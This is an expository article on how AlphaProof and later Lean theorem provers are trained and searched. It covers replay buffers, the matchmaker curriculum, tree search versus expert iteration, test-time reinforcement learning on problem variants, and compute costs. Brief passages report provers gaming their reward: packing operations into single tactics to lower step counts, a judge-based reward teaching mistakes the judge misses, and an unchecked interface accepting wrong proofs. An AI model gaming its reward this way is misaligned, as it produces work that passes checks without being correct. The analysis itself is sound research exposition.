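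*ProofCoder* (2026) better isolates the effect of the method by running both methods in the same system. Its test problems are software verification lemmas with no published proofs that a model could have memorized. The number of lemmas proved by the two versions differed by at most three in each of four settings, and the whole-proof version proved more in three of the four settings. The two versions rarely found the same proof.

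Yao tested a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, on 423 program-verification tasks. It solved 95.0 per cent of them by writing Lean and repairing it over as many as 50 calls. Yao then built a tree search in which each branch was a separate line of work by the model. The tree search solved more of the moderately difficult tasks and used less text, but the model working without the search did better on the hardest. Those seem to require a long run of corrections to a single attempt, which the search interrupts whenever it moves to another branch.

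Some newer systems combine the methods. *VERITAS* (2026) has a model write whole proofs and runs them in Lean. When a proof fails, the program keeps the steps before the first error and adds the resulting proof state to a search tree, so later attempts can start from there. It also tries replacing the failed step with Lean's automatic tactics, in case the rest of the proof was sound. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps one complete proof as its current best attempt and uses a language model to judge whether each proposed repair improves it.

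Reinforcement learning can also move step-by-step provers towards writing whole proofs at once, because a tactic counts as one step however much it contains. Wang and colleagues compared Reaper-1 before and after reinforcement learning on 151 problems that it could solve at both stages. The average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. Part of the change was real progress, since the later proofs made more use of intermediate results. The rest came from packing several operations into one tactic, which lowers the number of steps counted in the score without saving any work. AlphaProof's proof of problem 2 from the 2020 Olympiad has only two top-level tactics. One introduces Mathlib's inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means, and the other uses `nlinarith`, an automatic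 procedure for inequalities, to do the remaining algebra.

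## How the prover learns from its own proofs

The search can follow only the tactics that the prover network writes, so much of AlphaProof's skill has to come from training. The network went through three stages: pretraining on text, fine-tuning on human proofs from Mathlib, and reinforcement learning on proofs it had found itself. Hubert and colleagues give the settings for each stage, and the last row of this table multiplies them out:

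| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 300 billion tokens | 300,000 state-tactic pairs from Mathlib | a store of 60 million state-tactic pairs, plus the Mathlib pairs |
| Training steps | 3 million | 500 | 1 million |
| Examples per step | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Examples in total | 12.3 billion | 2 million | 4.1 billion |

### Before the first search

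In each pretraining example, the encoder could read up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the decoder could write up to 256. If most examples were that long, the network went through the dataset about 50 times.

Fine-tuning was far smaller. It used 300,000 state-tactic pairs, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic that a person used there, and went through them about seven times in 500 steps.

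AlphaZero needed no such preparation because random legal moves eventually finish a game of chess, and one side wins some of those games. Random text is almost never a valid tactic, so an untrained prover would have no successes to learn from. Kripner and Straka took NanoProof through the same stages on a smaller scale, training it first on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code and then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They also tried a stage in between, on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, but saw no improvement.

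Human proofs also need some preparation. Mathlib contributors tend to write compact lines that do several things at once, but a step-by-step prover needs examples of small steps. Kripner and Straka therefore split a line that performs several rewrites into separate tactics, and turned each proof nested inside another tactic into its own goal.

### Learning from a found proof

During the main training, AlphaProof repeatedly picked one of its machine-translated statements and searched for a proof. Google DeepMind says this process ran for weeks before the contest and that each verified proof reinforced the network. The steps of these proofs went into a *replay buffer*, which stores examples for training.

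For instance, the two-tactic proof of B from the hypotheses A and A → B gives two examples. When the goal is B, the right tactic is `apply hab` and two steps remain. When the goal is A, the right tactic is `exact ha` and one step remains. If a proof branches, the number of remaining steps is the length of the longest branch.

Wang and colleagues give the quantity that training reduces in their own version, Reaper-1. With AlphaProof's weights it becomes

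*l* = −log *P*(*a* | *s*) − 0.001 · log *B*(*d* | *s*)

Here *P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gives to the successful tactic *a* in state *s*, and *B*(*d* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the correct number of remaining steps, *d*. If the network gives the successful tactic a 2 per cent chance, the first term is 3.9, and raising that chance to 20 per cent lowers the term to 1.6. The second term is usually far smaller because its weight is small, so training mostly changes which tactics the network writes.

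AlphaZero trains its policy to copy the share of visits that the search gave each move, in every position of a game, including games it lost. Reaper-1 instead copies the single tactic that a successful proof used in each state. AlphaProof probably does the same, since its store holds pairs of states and tactics. Wang and colleagues describe this training as a form of expert iteration that uses tree search to find proofs.

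One example in ten still came from Mathlib. Over a million steps, that amounts to about 410 million examples from 300,000 pairs, so the network trained on each pair nearly 1,400 times. Kripner and Straka, who use the same proportion, say it makes training more stable.

A proof the prover finds can also contain steps that achieve nothing, and the network will learn those as readily as the useful ones. NanoProof once used 30 tactics to prove x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), though three were enough. Many of the 30 only rearranged the equation. Kripner and Straka's program tries deleting each step and keeps the deletion if the rest of the proof still works. In one training run it shortened 59 per cent of the proofs that had more than one tactic, and it stored only the shortened versions. Late in Reaper-1's training, Wang and colleagues kept at most two proofs of each theorem, choosing those with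 the fewest steps by their measure.

### Learning from a failed search

NanoProof and Reaper-1 store steps only from complete proofs, so the network learns nothing from a failed search. AlphaProof's published settings include weights for the policy and the value but none for failed tactics, which suggests that AlphaProof works the same way.

A failed proof search is hard to learn from because it has many possible causes. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a proof attempt can go on indefinitely, unlike a game, which ends in a win or a loss. When a search runs out of time, the statement may be false, the approach may be wrong, or the search may have been a few steps from a proof.

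The drawback of ignoring failures is that Reaper-1 learns its value estimates only from states on the way to a proof, never from dead ends. This may be one reason why removing the estimates made so little difference to its search.

Lean reports which tactics it rejects, so failures do provide some information. Soon after the 2024 contest, in a Lean forum discussion opened by Wieser, Jason Rute suggested that rejected tactics and closed subgoals could both serve as training signals. Xin and colleagues tested part of this idea by training their network to prefer the tactics that worked in a successful proof over ones that Lean had rejected in the same states. With 2,048 attempts per problem, the network's score on miniF2F rose from 70.38 to 70.83 per cent, a gain much smaller than the three or four points by which they saw results vary between runs.

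Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave partial credit to whole proofs that failed. They scored the tactics before the first error higher than the faulty tactic and everything after it, counting the later steps as failures because they built on an invalid one. This raised one model from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent on miniF2F with 64 attempts, but left it at about 19 per cent on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. They report that partial credit did better than pass-or-fail scoring in most settings. The weakness of partial credit is that a tactic can run without error and still leave a goal that cannot be proved.

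### Choosing the next problem

AlphaProof's failures affect its training through the program that schedules the attempts, which Hubert and colleagues call the *matchmaker*. It determines which statement to try, whether to prove or disprove it, and how long to search.

The matchmaker chooses at random, but it gives each statement a weight that depends on AlphaProof's record with it. Hubert and colleagues list the weights and thresholds, and Kripner and Straka explain how they fit together:

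| Status | AlphaProof's record | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | fewer than 8 attempts, or some successes | 1.0 |
| Undecided | at least 8 attempts and no success | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | at least 12 proofs in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | a proof of the negation | 0 |

In a collection of 1,000 statements, 100 might be interesting, 400 undecided, 300 fully proved and 200 disproved. These groups would have weights of 100, 40, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 140.3. The interesting statements would therefore receive 71 per cent of the attempts, although they make up a tenth of the collection. The undecided ones would receive 29 per cent and the fully proved ones 0.2 per cent. The small weight for fully proved statements lets AlphaProof return to them occasionally.

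Each statement is weighted individually, so a large enough backlog of undecided statements can still take up most of the attempts. If 990 of the 1,000 statements were undecided and ten were interesting, the undecided ones would receive 91 per cent of the attempts.

AlphaProof uses half of its attempts at a statement to try to disprove it. These attempts are wasted if the statement is true, but if it is false, a single disproof permanently removes it from training, so AlphaProof doesn't run longer and longer searches for a proof that does not exist. The network can also learn from the steps of a disproof, as it does from any other proof.

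The length of a search depends on earlier failures. The first attempt at a statement can last 250 rounds, and each failure multiplies the limit by 1.17, up to a maximum of 16,000. After *n* failures the limit is therefore

250 × 1.17ⁿ rounds, or 16,000 if that is smaller

Each failure multiplies the limit by 1.17, up to a maximum of 16,000 rounds, which is 64 times the starting value. The limit is about 14,800 rounds after 26 failures and reaches the maximum on the 27th.

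This gradual growth saves a lot of computation. The 27 failed attempts would use about 100,000 rounds in total, whereas 27 attempts at the maximum length would use 432,000. An easy statement needs no more than 250 rounds for its first proof. The growth is also slow in practice, because the statement becomes undecided after eight failures and is then attempted only a tenth as often. In the time this statement takes to fail 27 times, one that stayed interesting would be attempted about 200 times.

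Together these rules produce a curriculum without anyone grading the problems by difficulty. Suppose AlphaProof fails to prove an inequality in its first eight attempts. The inequality's weight drops to 0.1 while the network trains on easier statements. On the 15th attempt the search can last about 2,250 rounds, and by then the network may write better tactics. If AlphaProof finds a proof, the inequality becomes interesting again, and AlphaProof returns to it often until it can prove the statement reliably. The matchmaker then rarely selects it. Difficulty is relative to the current network, so it changes as the network improves.

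A human grader would have to predict which problems are hard for a machine, and those may differ from the ones that are hard for people. But the matchmaker can only reorder the statements it has, not write new ones, so it cannot help if the collection has nothing between what AlphaProof can already prove and what is far beyond it.

Other systems also concentrate on problems at the edge of their ability. Before each round of training, Xin and colleagues removed every statement that their prover could solve using only its most confident tactics. In the samples they published, the average length of a new proof grew from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one. Reaper-1's proofs became shorter with training, but Wang and colleagues measured them on a fixed set of problems, while Xin and colleagues' prover moved on to harder ones. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning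 via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which trains a model to write proofs in ordinary language, adds a problem to its store of past successes only if exactly one proof in a group of attempts succeeded.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler schedule for most of Reaper-1's training. They went through their roughly 25,000 problems four times, doubling the search length each time. The share of problems the prover solved in a single attempt rose from 19 to 45 per cent, but progress had begun to level off by the third pass. It picked up again when they switched to small batches, with eight attempts at each problem and searches of up to 8,192 rounds. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear which of them helped.

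### The kernel as the reward

AlphaProof's reward depends on whether Lean accepts the finished proof. Lean's kernel applies fixed rules, so confident wording or a resemblance to correct proofs doesn't affect the reward. Training on proofs in ordinary language usually depends on another model's judgment. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* bases its reward on a judge's assessment of the whole argument, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation and is vulnerable to the judge's quirks. A model trained this way can learn to make mistakes that its judge misses.

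The same thing can happen with Lean if the training program doesn't check proofs with the kernel. Lean's interactive interface accepted 12 wrong proofs from NanoProof. If those had gone into the replay buffer, training would have made the network more likely to produce others like them.

A later version of the interface rechecked the entire unfinished proof after every tactic, so the total work grew with the square of the proof's length. It also rejected some valid proofs once they had split into branches, because a check made in one branch treated the other as incomplete. Kripner and Straka fixed this by checking only the part that the latest tactic had added.

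Proofs of mistranslated statements earn rewards even if the checker is perfect. If the mistake has made a problem trivial, the matchmaker limits the wasted training, since 12 proofs in a row reduce the statement's weight to a thousandth of its original value. The matchmaker cannot detect a mistranslated statement that is still hard to prove. Such a statement can be good practice in Lean, although it may bias the network towards kinds of problems that rarely appear in contests.

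The reward also doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the proof. Lean users on the forum found pointless steps and bizarre notation in the contest solutions that Google DeepMind published. One participant, Kevin Lacker, compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which played aimless moves once it was winning because a narrow win counted as much as a large one. Another asked whether the system should get a larger reward for shorter proofs.

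AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic along the longest branch, but this has only a limited effect on style. The search stops at the first complete proof, even if a shorter one exists. Useless steps in a side branch aren't penalized as long as it remains shorter than the longest one, and a convoluted tactic loses no more points than a simple one. Rute thought that cleaning up a correct proof would be much easier than finding one, so a separate program could do it afterwards.

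### Tree search against expert iteration

Stanislas Polu, who had worked on GPT-f and on expert iteration in Lean, wrote on Twitter in 2024 that he doubted AlphaProof needed a search like AlphaZero's. He had tried hard to benefit from Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search, but had never convinced himself that it was better than sampling proofs directly and retraining on the successes. He asked whether the reference to AlphaZero was "just marketing or a core element of the solution," and bet that simple expert iteration would work nicely.

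The one exception he allowed was that tree search might pass the value estimates, and preferences such as one for short proofs, back into the model. Expert iteration can do this only indirectly, by replacing the best known proof in the training data when it finds a better one.

Rute replied that the comparison mixed two things, because AlphaZero's method is both a way to search and a way to learn. He was not sure it was the best way to search, but he said it was a much faster way to learn than expert iteration, citing an appendix to Lample and colleagues' 2022 paper. He added that something better than either might exist.

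Details that have come out since then support part of each position. If AlphaProof learns as Reaper-1 does, by copying the tactics in successful proofs, its learning rule is close to the one Polu favoured. But, roughly as in the exception Polu described, the search that finds those proofs is much more elaborate than direct sampling, and its value estimates and step penalty can influence which proof it finds first.

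In 2025 Xin and colleagues made the strongest case for a simpler search. Their prover, which has 7 billion parameters, uses *best-first search* and no value estimates at all. It always continues from the state with the highest score, where a state reached after *L* tactics scores

(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*ᵅ

and each *p* is the probability that the network gave to one of those tactics. Suppose one path has two tactics with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has ten tactics with a probability of 0.8 each. With α = 0, the short path scores −1.39 and the long one −2.23, so the search prefers the short one. With α = 0.5 the scores are −0.98 and −0.71, and the preference reverses. The exponent thus corrects the method's bias against long proofs, which had been one of the main objections to it.

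With α at 0.5, the prover solved 70.8 per cent of miniF2F's test problems, using up to about 2.5 million tactics per problem. InternLM2.5-StepProver, which combined best-first search with value estimates, had solved 65.9 per cent with a limit of 4.9 million. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had used Monte Carlo tree search and solved 63.5 per cent, but with only about 200,000. These systems also had different starting models and training data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the search. They do show that a prover could lead the field in early 2025 without AlphaZero-style tree search. The prover's successor, BFS-Prover-V2, also uses expert iteration and best-first search, and it came close to solving the whole benchmark with a planner's help. When its progress stalled, Xin, Zheng and colleagues filtered the accumulated proofs heavily and retrained the model on what remained (*Scaling up Multi-Turn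 Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, 2025).

Some provers train without search. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 whole proofs of each statement and rewarded those that Lean accepted. Their best model solved 59.8 per cent of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts at each, 2.2 percentage points more than the model it started from. That gain includes the effect of additional training on existing proofs, so reinforcement learning without search contributed little. However, the starting model was already a specialised prover, which left less room for improvement.

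According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, tree search explores more widely and can reuse proof states it has already reached, but it is slow, can be unstable to train, and needs fast tools for running Lean. Results on miniF2F suggest that a good policy and repeated retraining matter more than the choice of search. Those results are less informative about Olympiad problems, where a proof may depend on a tactic that the network would rarely sample. Kripner and Straka note that best-first search did well with a large pretrained policy and no value estimates, but leave open whether it would also beat a search that, like AlphaProof's, handles subgoals separately and has a trained value network. A direct test would train two copies of the same network on the same statements with equal computation, changing only the search.

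## Training on variants of one problem, and what extra computation bought

After the main training, AlphaProof did well on most competition benchmarks but, as Krywko reports, still struggled with the hardest problems. For those, it trains further on a large set of *variants*, statements related to the original problem, and keeps trying the original as it improves. Google DeepMind calls this *test-time reinforcement learning*, or TTRL. Most systems keep their neural network's parameters fixed during test time, the period after training when people use a system on new problems. AlphaProof changes them, but Lemmata notes that it uses the changes only for the problem at hand. It starts the next hard problem from the general network again.

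### More attempts, longer searches and further training

The simplest way to spend more computation on a problem is to try it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*Compile to Compress* (2026) uses this formula for provers that write many separate proofs. A thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one successful proof if *p* is one in a thousand, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if *p* is one in a million. Failed attempts don't help, because *p* is the same on the last attempt as on the first.

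A longer tree search wastes less, since many proof attempts can share the same opening steps. But Rute (2024) pointed out in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a Lean forum discussion, that the branches share nothing else. If the search has difficulty with a certain type of subgoal in one branch, it can meet the same difficulty later in another and has to start from nothing. AlphaProof's search also adds new tactics so slowly that even a proof state with a million visits would receive only 240.

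Rute argued that reinforcement learning lets progress in one of these attempts help all the others. Training on a successful proof makes its steps more likely everywhere, including in other branches and in separate searches with different settings. Rute expected this to take a lot of computation, but to be more efficient than the alternatives once a system spends hours or days on one problem.

The advantage is largest when a proof needs several unlikely steps. Suppose a proof depends on two steps, and the network writes each of them once in 10,000 tactics. A search that samples six tactics at each point has a 0.06 per cent chance of finding either step and about one chance in 2.8 million of finding both. AlphaProof would prove a variant that needs only the first step about once in 1,700 searches. If training on that proof and others like it raised the step's frequency to one in 20, six tactics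 would include it 26 per cent of the time. Other variants could do the same for the second step. About one in 14 searches for the original proof would then find both steps.

This works only if some variants need one of the steps without the other and the network then tries that step on the original problem, neither of which is guaranteed.

Training at test time was not new in 2024. In the same discussion, Tyler Josephson mentioned Jack Cole's work on ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, in which a language model trains further while solving them. The model can train on the few worked examples that come with each ARC puzzle, but a theorem comes with none, so AlphaProof needs something else to train on. Rute knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that had used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem.

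### What counts as a variant

Kevin Lacker remarked in the forum discussion that a person stuck on a statement about every whole number *n* will often try *n* = 1, 2 and 3 first. Some of AlphaProof's variants are special cases of this kind. According to Rute, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave three examples in a podcast interview: proving the statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* also lists generalizations, analogous statements about other mathematical objects, and small automatic changes to the hypotheses. According to the same lectures, a large language model writes the variants. Krywko mentions variants only loosely connected to the original problem.

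As an illustration, take a well-known inequality for positive real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*:

*a*/(*b* + *c*) + *b*/(*c* + *a*) + *c*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ 3/2

A system could generate these variants, among many others:

| Variant | Relation to the original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assume *a* = *b* | special case | true and easier |
| Replace 3/2 with 1 | weaker conclusion | true and much easier |
| (*x* + *y* + *z*)(1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*) ≥ 9 for positive *x*, *y*, *z* | useful lemma | true |
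| The same pattern with four variables and a bound of 2 | analogue | true |
| Allow negative numbers | generalization | false |
| The same pattern with *n* variables and a bound of *n*/2 | generalization | false |

The lemma provides most of a proof of the original inequality. If *x* = *b* + *c*, *y* = *c* + *a* and *z* = *a* + *b*, the left side of the original inequality equals half the lemma's left side, minus 3, which is at least 9/2 − 3 = 3/2. A network trained on the lemma may be more likely to try this substitution.

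The false variants are useful too. The variant that allows negative numbers fails at *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = −3, where the sum is −2.5, so any proof of the original has to use the fact that the numbers are positive. The last variant is harder to judge, because it holds for every number of variables from 3 to 13 and first fails at 14. AlphaProof therefore tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, as it does in the main training.

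Accounts differ on how many variants AlphaProof uses. Hubert and colleagues refer to "millions of related problem variants" in their abstract. The DAIR.AI Academy gives hundreds of thousands in its summary of their article, as do Boulay, Moulin and Chai in slides for a university class. Both figures could be right if the smaller is for one problem and the larger is a total for several, but none of these sources explains the difference.

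### The training loop and its settings

TTRL uses the same loop as the main training, but on the target statement and its variants. Starting from the general network, AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these statements, trains on the proofs it finds, and searches again with the updated network. It repeats this until it proves the target or uses up its budget.

AlphaProof can make progress by training on variants even if every attempt at the target problem fails. It probably learns only from complete proofs, so training on an unproved target alone would change nothing. The variants are therefore essential, because AlphaProof can prove some of them and learn from those proofs.

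Hubert and colleagues published the settings that differ from those of the main training:

| | Main training | TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples from earlier data | 10% | 25% |
| Source of the earlier data | Mathlib | Mathlib and the main training |
| Size of the replay buffer | 60 million state-tactic pairs | 20 million |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Failures before a statement is "undecided" | 8 | 5 |
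| Length of the first search | 250 rounds | 125 rounds |
| Increase after each failure | 17% | 100% |

The larger share of earlier data probably helps the network keep its general skills. A network that trains for a long time on a narrow set of statements can get worse at other problems, and the final proof may need routine algebra or facts about divisibility that few variants require. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* omits the earlier data when it describes the training data as only the target and its variants.

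The search length grows much faster than before. After *n* failures, the limit is

125 × 2ⁿ rounds

If the main training's cap of 16,000 rounds still applies, the search limit reaches it after seven failures, compared with 27 in the main training. The seven failed searches use 15,875 rounds in total, so the eighth can be longer than the first seven combined. A state needs 2,155 visits to get a second batch of tactics, which becomes possible on the sixth attempt instead of the 15th.

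This schedule suits TTRL, where only one statement matters and the time to prove it is limited. Starting with shorter searches also lets AlphaProof get through the easy variants quickly. During the main training, AlphaProof can put off most hard statements, because it has millions of others to learn from and the network will be stronger when it returns to them.

The figure of 2.5 million training steps may be an upper limit that few runs reached. At the main training's batch size, that many steps would use about 10 billion examples for one problem, two and a half times as many as the entire main training used. That would be difficult to fit into the budgets that Hubert and colleagues report for TTRL.

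### Results by subject and budget

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on two benchmarks. *formal-imo* is DeepMind's collection of past Olympiad problems, without conventional geometry, stated in Lean. *putnam-test* is part of PutnamBench, a similar collection of Putnam problems. They measured the computation spent on each problem in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The first two columns of results are for tree search with the general network, and the last two are for TTRL:

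| | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | TTRL, 50 TPU-days | TTRL, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal-imo: algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| formal-imo: number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| formal-imo: combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| putnam-test: algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| putnam-test: analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
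| putnam-test: geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| putnam-test: linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| putnam-test: number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The computation for each problem grows 360-fold from the first budget to the second, 100-fold from the second to the third, and 10-fold from the third to the fourth, or 360,000-fold across the table. This increase raised the share of Olympiad algebra problems solved from 44.8 to 72.6 per cent. In combinatorics it added only nine percentage points, and AlphaProof still failed on four problems out of five.

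With two minutes per problem on one chip, AlphaProof solved more than 40 per cent of Olympiad algebra problems and of Putnam analysis problems. The remaining problems took much more compute, as the rest of the table shows.

Because the budgets grow by such different factors, the fairer comparison is the average gain per tenfold increase in computation. In Olympiad number theory, that gain was 8.9 percentage points between the two search budgets, 4.5 between the longer search and the smaller TTRL budget, and 5.4 between the two TTRL budgets. Longer searches were already helping there, and switching to TTRL did not speed up the gains. In Olympiad algebra, the corresponding gains were 3.2, 7.4 and 4.7 points, so the largest came with the switch to TTRL.

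The most striking case is Putnam linear algebra, where a 360-fold increase in the search budget raised the rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Switching to TTRL then added 11.1 points, and increasing the budget another tenfold added 11.1 more. Analysis followed a similar pattern, gaining 2.9 points from the longer search and 21.3 from the two TTRL budgets together. In these subjects, the general network seems to have run out of useful tactics, so searching longer with it helped little. One possible reason is that the million problems used in the main training contained less undergraduate analysis and linear algebra than school-level algebra, which would leave more to learn from the variants.

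These percentages probably represent few problems. The last three rates for linear algebra match 3, 5 and 7 problems out of 18, so each increase between them may be only two problems.

The small number of problems may also explain why the geometry rate fell from 39.5 to 30.0 per cent even though AlphaProof had 100 times as much computation. The two TTRL rates match 6 and 7 problems out of 20. If there were 20 problems, 39.5 per cent would be 7.9 of them, presumably an average over several runs. The fall would then be about two problems, which could easily be chance. The fall would also mean that the TTRL rates don't automatically include every problem that search had already solved.

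A misprint is also possible. The rates for geometry and number theory at 12 TPU-hours are both exactly 39.5 per cent, and the rise in geometry from 4.3 per cent is by far the largest jump in the table. If the 39.5 per cent for geometry were lower, geometry would look like the other subjects.

Another inconsistency concerns Problem 2 of the 2024 Olympiad, one of the three that AlphaProof solved. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, Thomas Moulin asked on 26 February 2026 why a chart in the article marks this problem as unsolved when the article also prints AlphaProof's complete proof of it. Nobody had answered when the archive was last updated two days later. Wieser had said in the thread that the printed contest proofs are effectively the ones Google DeepMind released in 2024, so the chart may show a separate benchmark run that failed where the contest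 run had succeeded. If so, success on a hard problem depends partly on luck, such as which variants the system happens to generate, and a single run per problem measures only roughly what TTRL can do.

### Did the training help, or only the computation?

The table alone is not enough to answer this question, because the method and the compute budget change together. AlphaProof used only search at budgets up to 12 TPU-hours and only TTRL at budgets of 50 TPU-days or more. The table has no row for search at 50 or 500 TPU-days.

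The same difficulty affects a figure in the DAIR.AI Academy's summary, which says TTRL solved 15 percentage points more of the problems than extensive tree search. On formal-imo, no subject had gained 15 points by 50 TPU-days, so if the figure is for that benchmark, it must compare search at 12 TPU-hours with TTRL at 500 TPU-days. In that case TTRL had a thousand times as much computation, and search might have solved some of those problems with the same amount.

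Some evidence suggests that longer search would not have been enough. Search had nearly stalled in linear algebra, analysis and combinatorics before the switch to TTRL. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* states that TTRL often finds strategies that the general network could not find in days of searching, but gives no figures. Kohli said in the podcast that earlier approaches could not have solved the contest problems even with months of computing, and Rute took this as a sign that training on variants was the main advance. But those earlier systems also lacked AlphaProof's network and main training, so the comparison doesn't show how far AlphaProof's own search would have gone.

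In 2024 Rute looked forward to experiments that would settle the matter by removing one part of the system at a time. The most direct experiment would give the general network 500 TPU-days of search on each problem, divided into many separate searches because, as Rute noted, several searches usually do better than a single enormous one. If TTRL still solved more problems, the extra solutions would come from training and not from computation alone.

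Two further experiments would show what kind of training matters. In the first, AlphaProof would use the TTRL budget to train on unrelated problems from its main training. If that worked nearly as well, the gain would come mostly from longer training rather than from the variants. In the second, AlphaProof would prove the variants and make them available to its search as lemmas, without updating the network. This would separate the value of knowing that a variant is true from the value of training on it.

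Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* how much a fixed amount of computation can improve a model's answer to a hard prompt. For TTRL, that amount would have to cover everything done for one problem, including writing the variants and training the network. The results could be plotted as in Yao's thesis on program verification, which shows the share of tasks solved against the amount of text the model produced, with a curve for each method. Readers can then see which method is better for a given amount of text and where the curves cross.

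The choice of search and test problems would also matter. *Compile to Compress* compares four ways to use proof attempts: writing separate proofs, repeatedly repairing one proof, a random tree search that mixes the two, and a tree search guided by value estimates. The random tree search beat both of the simpler methods, and the guided search did better still, especially on hard problems. Comparing TTRL with a weak search would therefore make TTRL look better than it is. On easy problems, direct sampling already succeeds so often that other methods can improve on it only slightly. A fair test of TTRL needs problems that a strong search has failed to solve.

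It also needs problems that the system has not practised on. Rute raised this point about DeepSeek-Prover, whose makers had collected training problems from the web. If those included the benchmark's problems in ordinary language, the system had tried them repeatedly during training. Its score would then partly measure reinforcement learning on the test problems, much as in TTRL, but with the computation counted as training.

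### The cost of training and of solving

The main training took tens of thousands of TPU-days, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. This is an order-of-magnitude figure from a secondary source that contains some errors. For example, *Lectures* lists several TPU-days per problem for TTRL, but the smallest TTRL budget that Hubert and colleagues list is 50 TPU-days.

Google DeepMind does the main training once, and every later problem benefits from it. TTRL produces a specialist model for one problem, so it has to be run again for the next. At 500 TPU-days each, a hundred problems would take 50,000 TPU-days, about as much as the main training. The same hundred problems would take 50 TPU-days with the longer search and less than four TPU-hours with the shorter one. It therefore makes sense to try the searches first and save TTRL for problems that they don't solve. Hubert and colleagues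 likewise describe TTRL as a method for the most difficult problems.

Splitting the work among many chips shortens the time it takes but does not reduce the total computation. The longest time Google DeepMind reported for a contest problem was three days, and using 500 TPU-days in that time would take about 170 chips running continuously. Krywko reports that AlphaProof needed hundreds of TPU-days per problem, and that its designers acknowledge this is probably too expensive for most research groups.

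### Later systems that learn while solving

Later provers also work on related statements, but several store the results as text instead of changing the network. In the setting that uses the most computation, the system in *Seed-Prover* (2025) first generates about 5,000 conjectures related to a problem. It tries to prove or disprove each one and collects the successes in a pool of lemmas. It then gives the prover hundreds of the most promising lemmas to use on the original problem. Seed-Prover solved Problem 2 of the 2017 Olympiad and Problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 Olympiad this way.

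The first half of this procedure is very close to TTRL, but with far fewer statements. The second half resembles the experiment with lemmas and an unchanged network. The prover can use a lemma in its input immediately and cite it exactly. But the input can hold only a limited number of lemmas, and including one doesn't train the prover in the technique behind the proof. Training, by contrast, makes the network better at whole families of steps, but it takes many examples and a great deal of computation.

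Failed attempts can also help without any training. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a prover from the Chinese company ByteDance that writes a summary of each failed attempt and starts the next one from it. With eight chains of eight such attempts, it proved 359 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, or 54 per cent.

Seed-Prover 1.5 does much better when it can also divide a problem into parts. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, another turns it into a Lean outline with several unproved lemmas, and the prover works on each lemma. If a lemma is too hard, the system divides it again, and if a lemma turns out to be false, the system revises the outline. If it reaches four levels of division without success, it starts over with all the lemmas it has proved. Each doubling of computation added roughly the same number of solved problems. Most of the successes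 came in the first few hours, but a few took as long as 53 hours.

The full Seed-Prover 1.5 system solved 87.9 per cent of PutnamBench with 10 H20-days per problem, where an H20 is an Nvidia chip. For AlphaProof, *Seed-Prover 1.5* cites 56.1 per cent with 500 TPU-days. The comparison is not exact, because the chips differ and AlphaProof's score is for putnam-test, while Seed-Prover 1.5 attempted the whole benchmark. But these differences can't easily explain such a wide gap. By the end of 2025, a system with a fixed network could solve many more undergraduate problems than AlphaProof with TTRL, apparently with much less computation. This shows that there are ways to carry information from one attempt to the next that take less computation than training on variants. It doesn't show that training on variants is a poor method, because Seed-Prover 1.5 also had newer language models that could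 plan a proof in words.

Other groups have continued to change the network itself. In November 2025 Justin Asher, a participant in the forum discussion of AlphaProof, wondered when there would be enough computation to apply TTRL effectively to large language models, which he saw as a step towards systems that learn continuously. Such work had already begun. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) introduced a prover trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters. In *Kimina-Prover* (2025), Wang, Unsal and colleagues applied what they call test-time reinforcement learning search to large reasoning models of this kind and reported state-of-the-art results on formal benchmarks.

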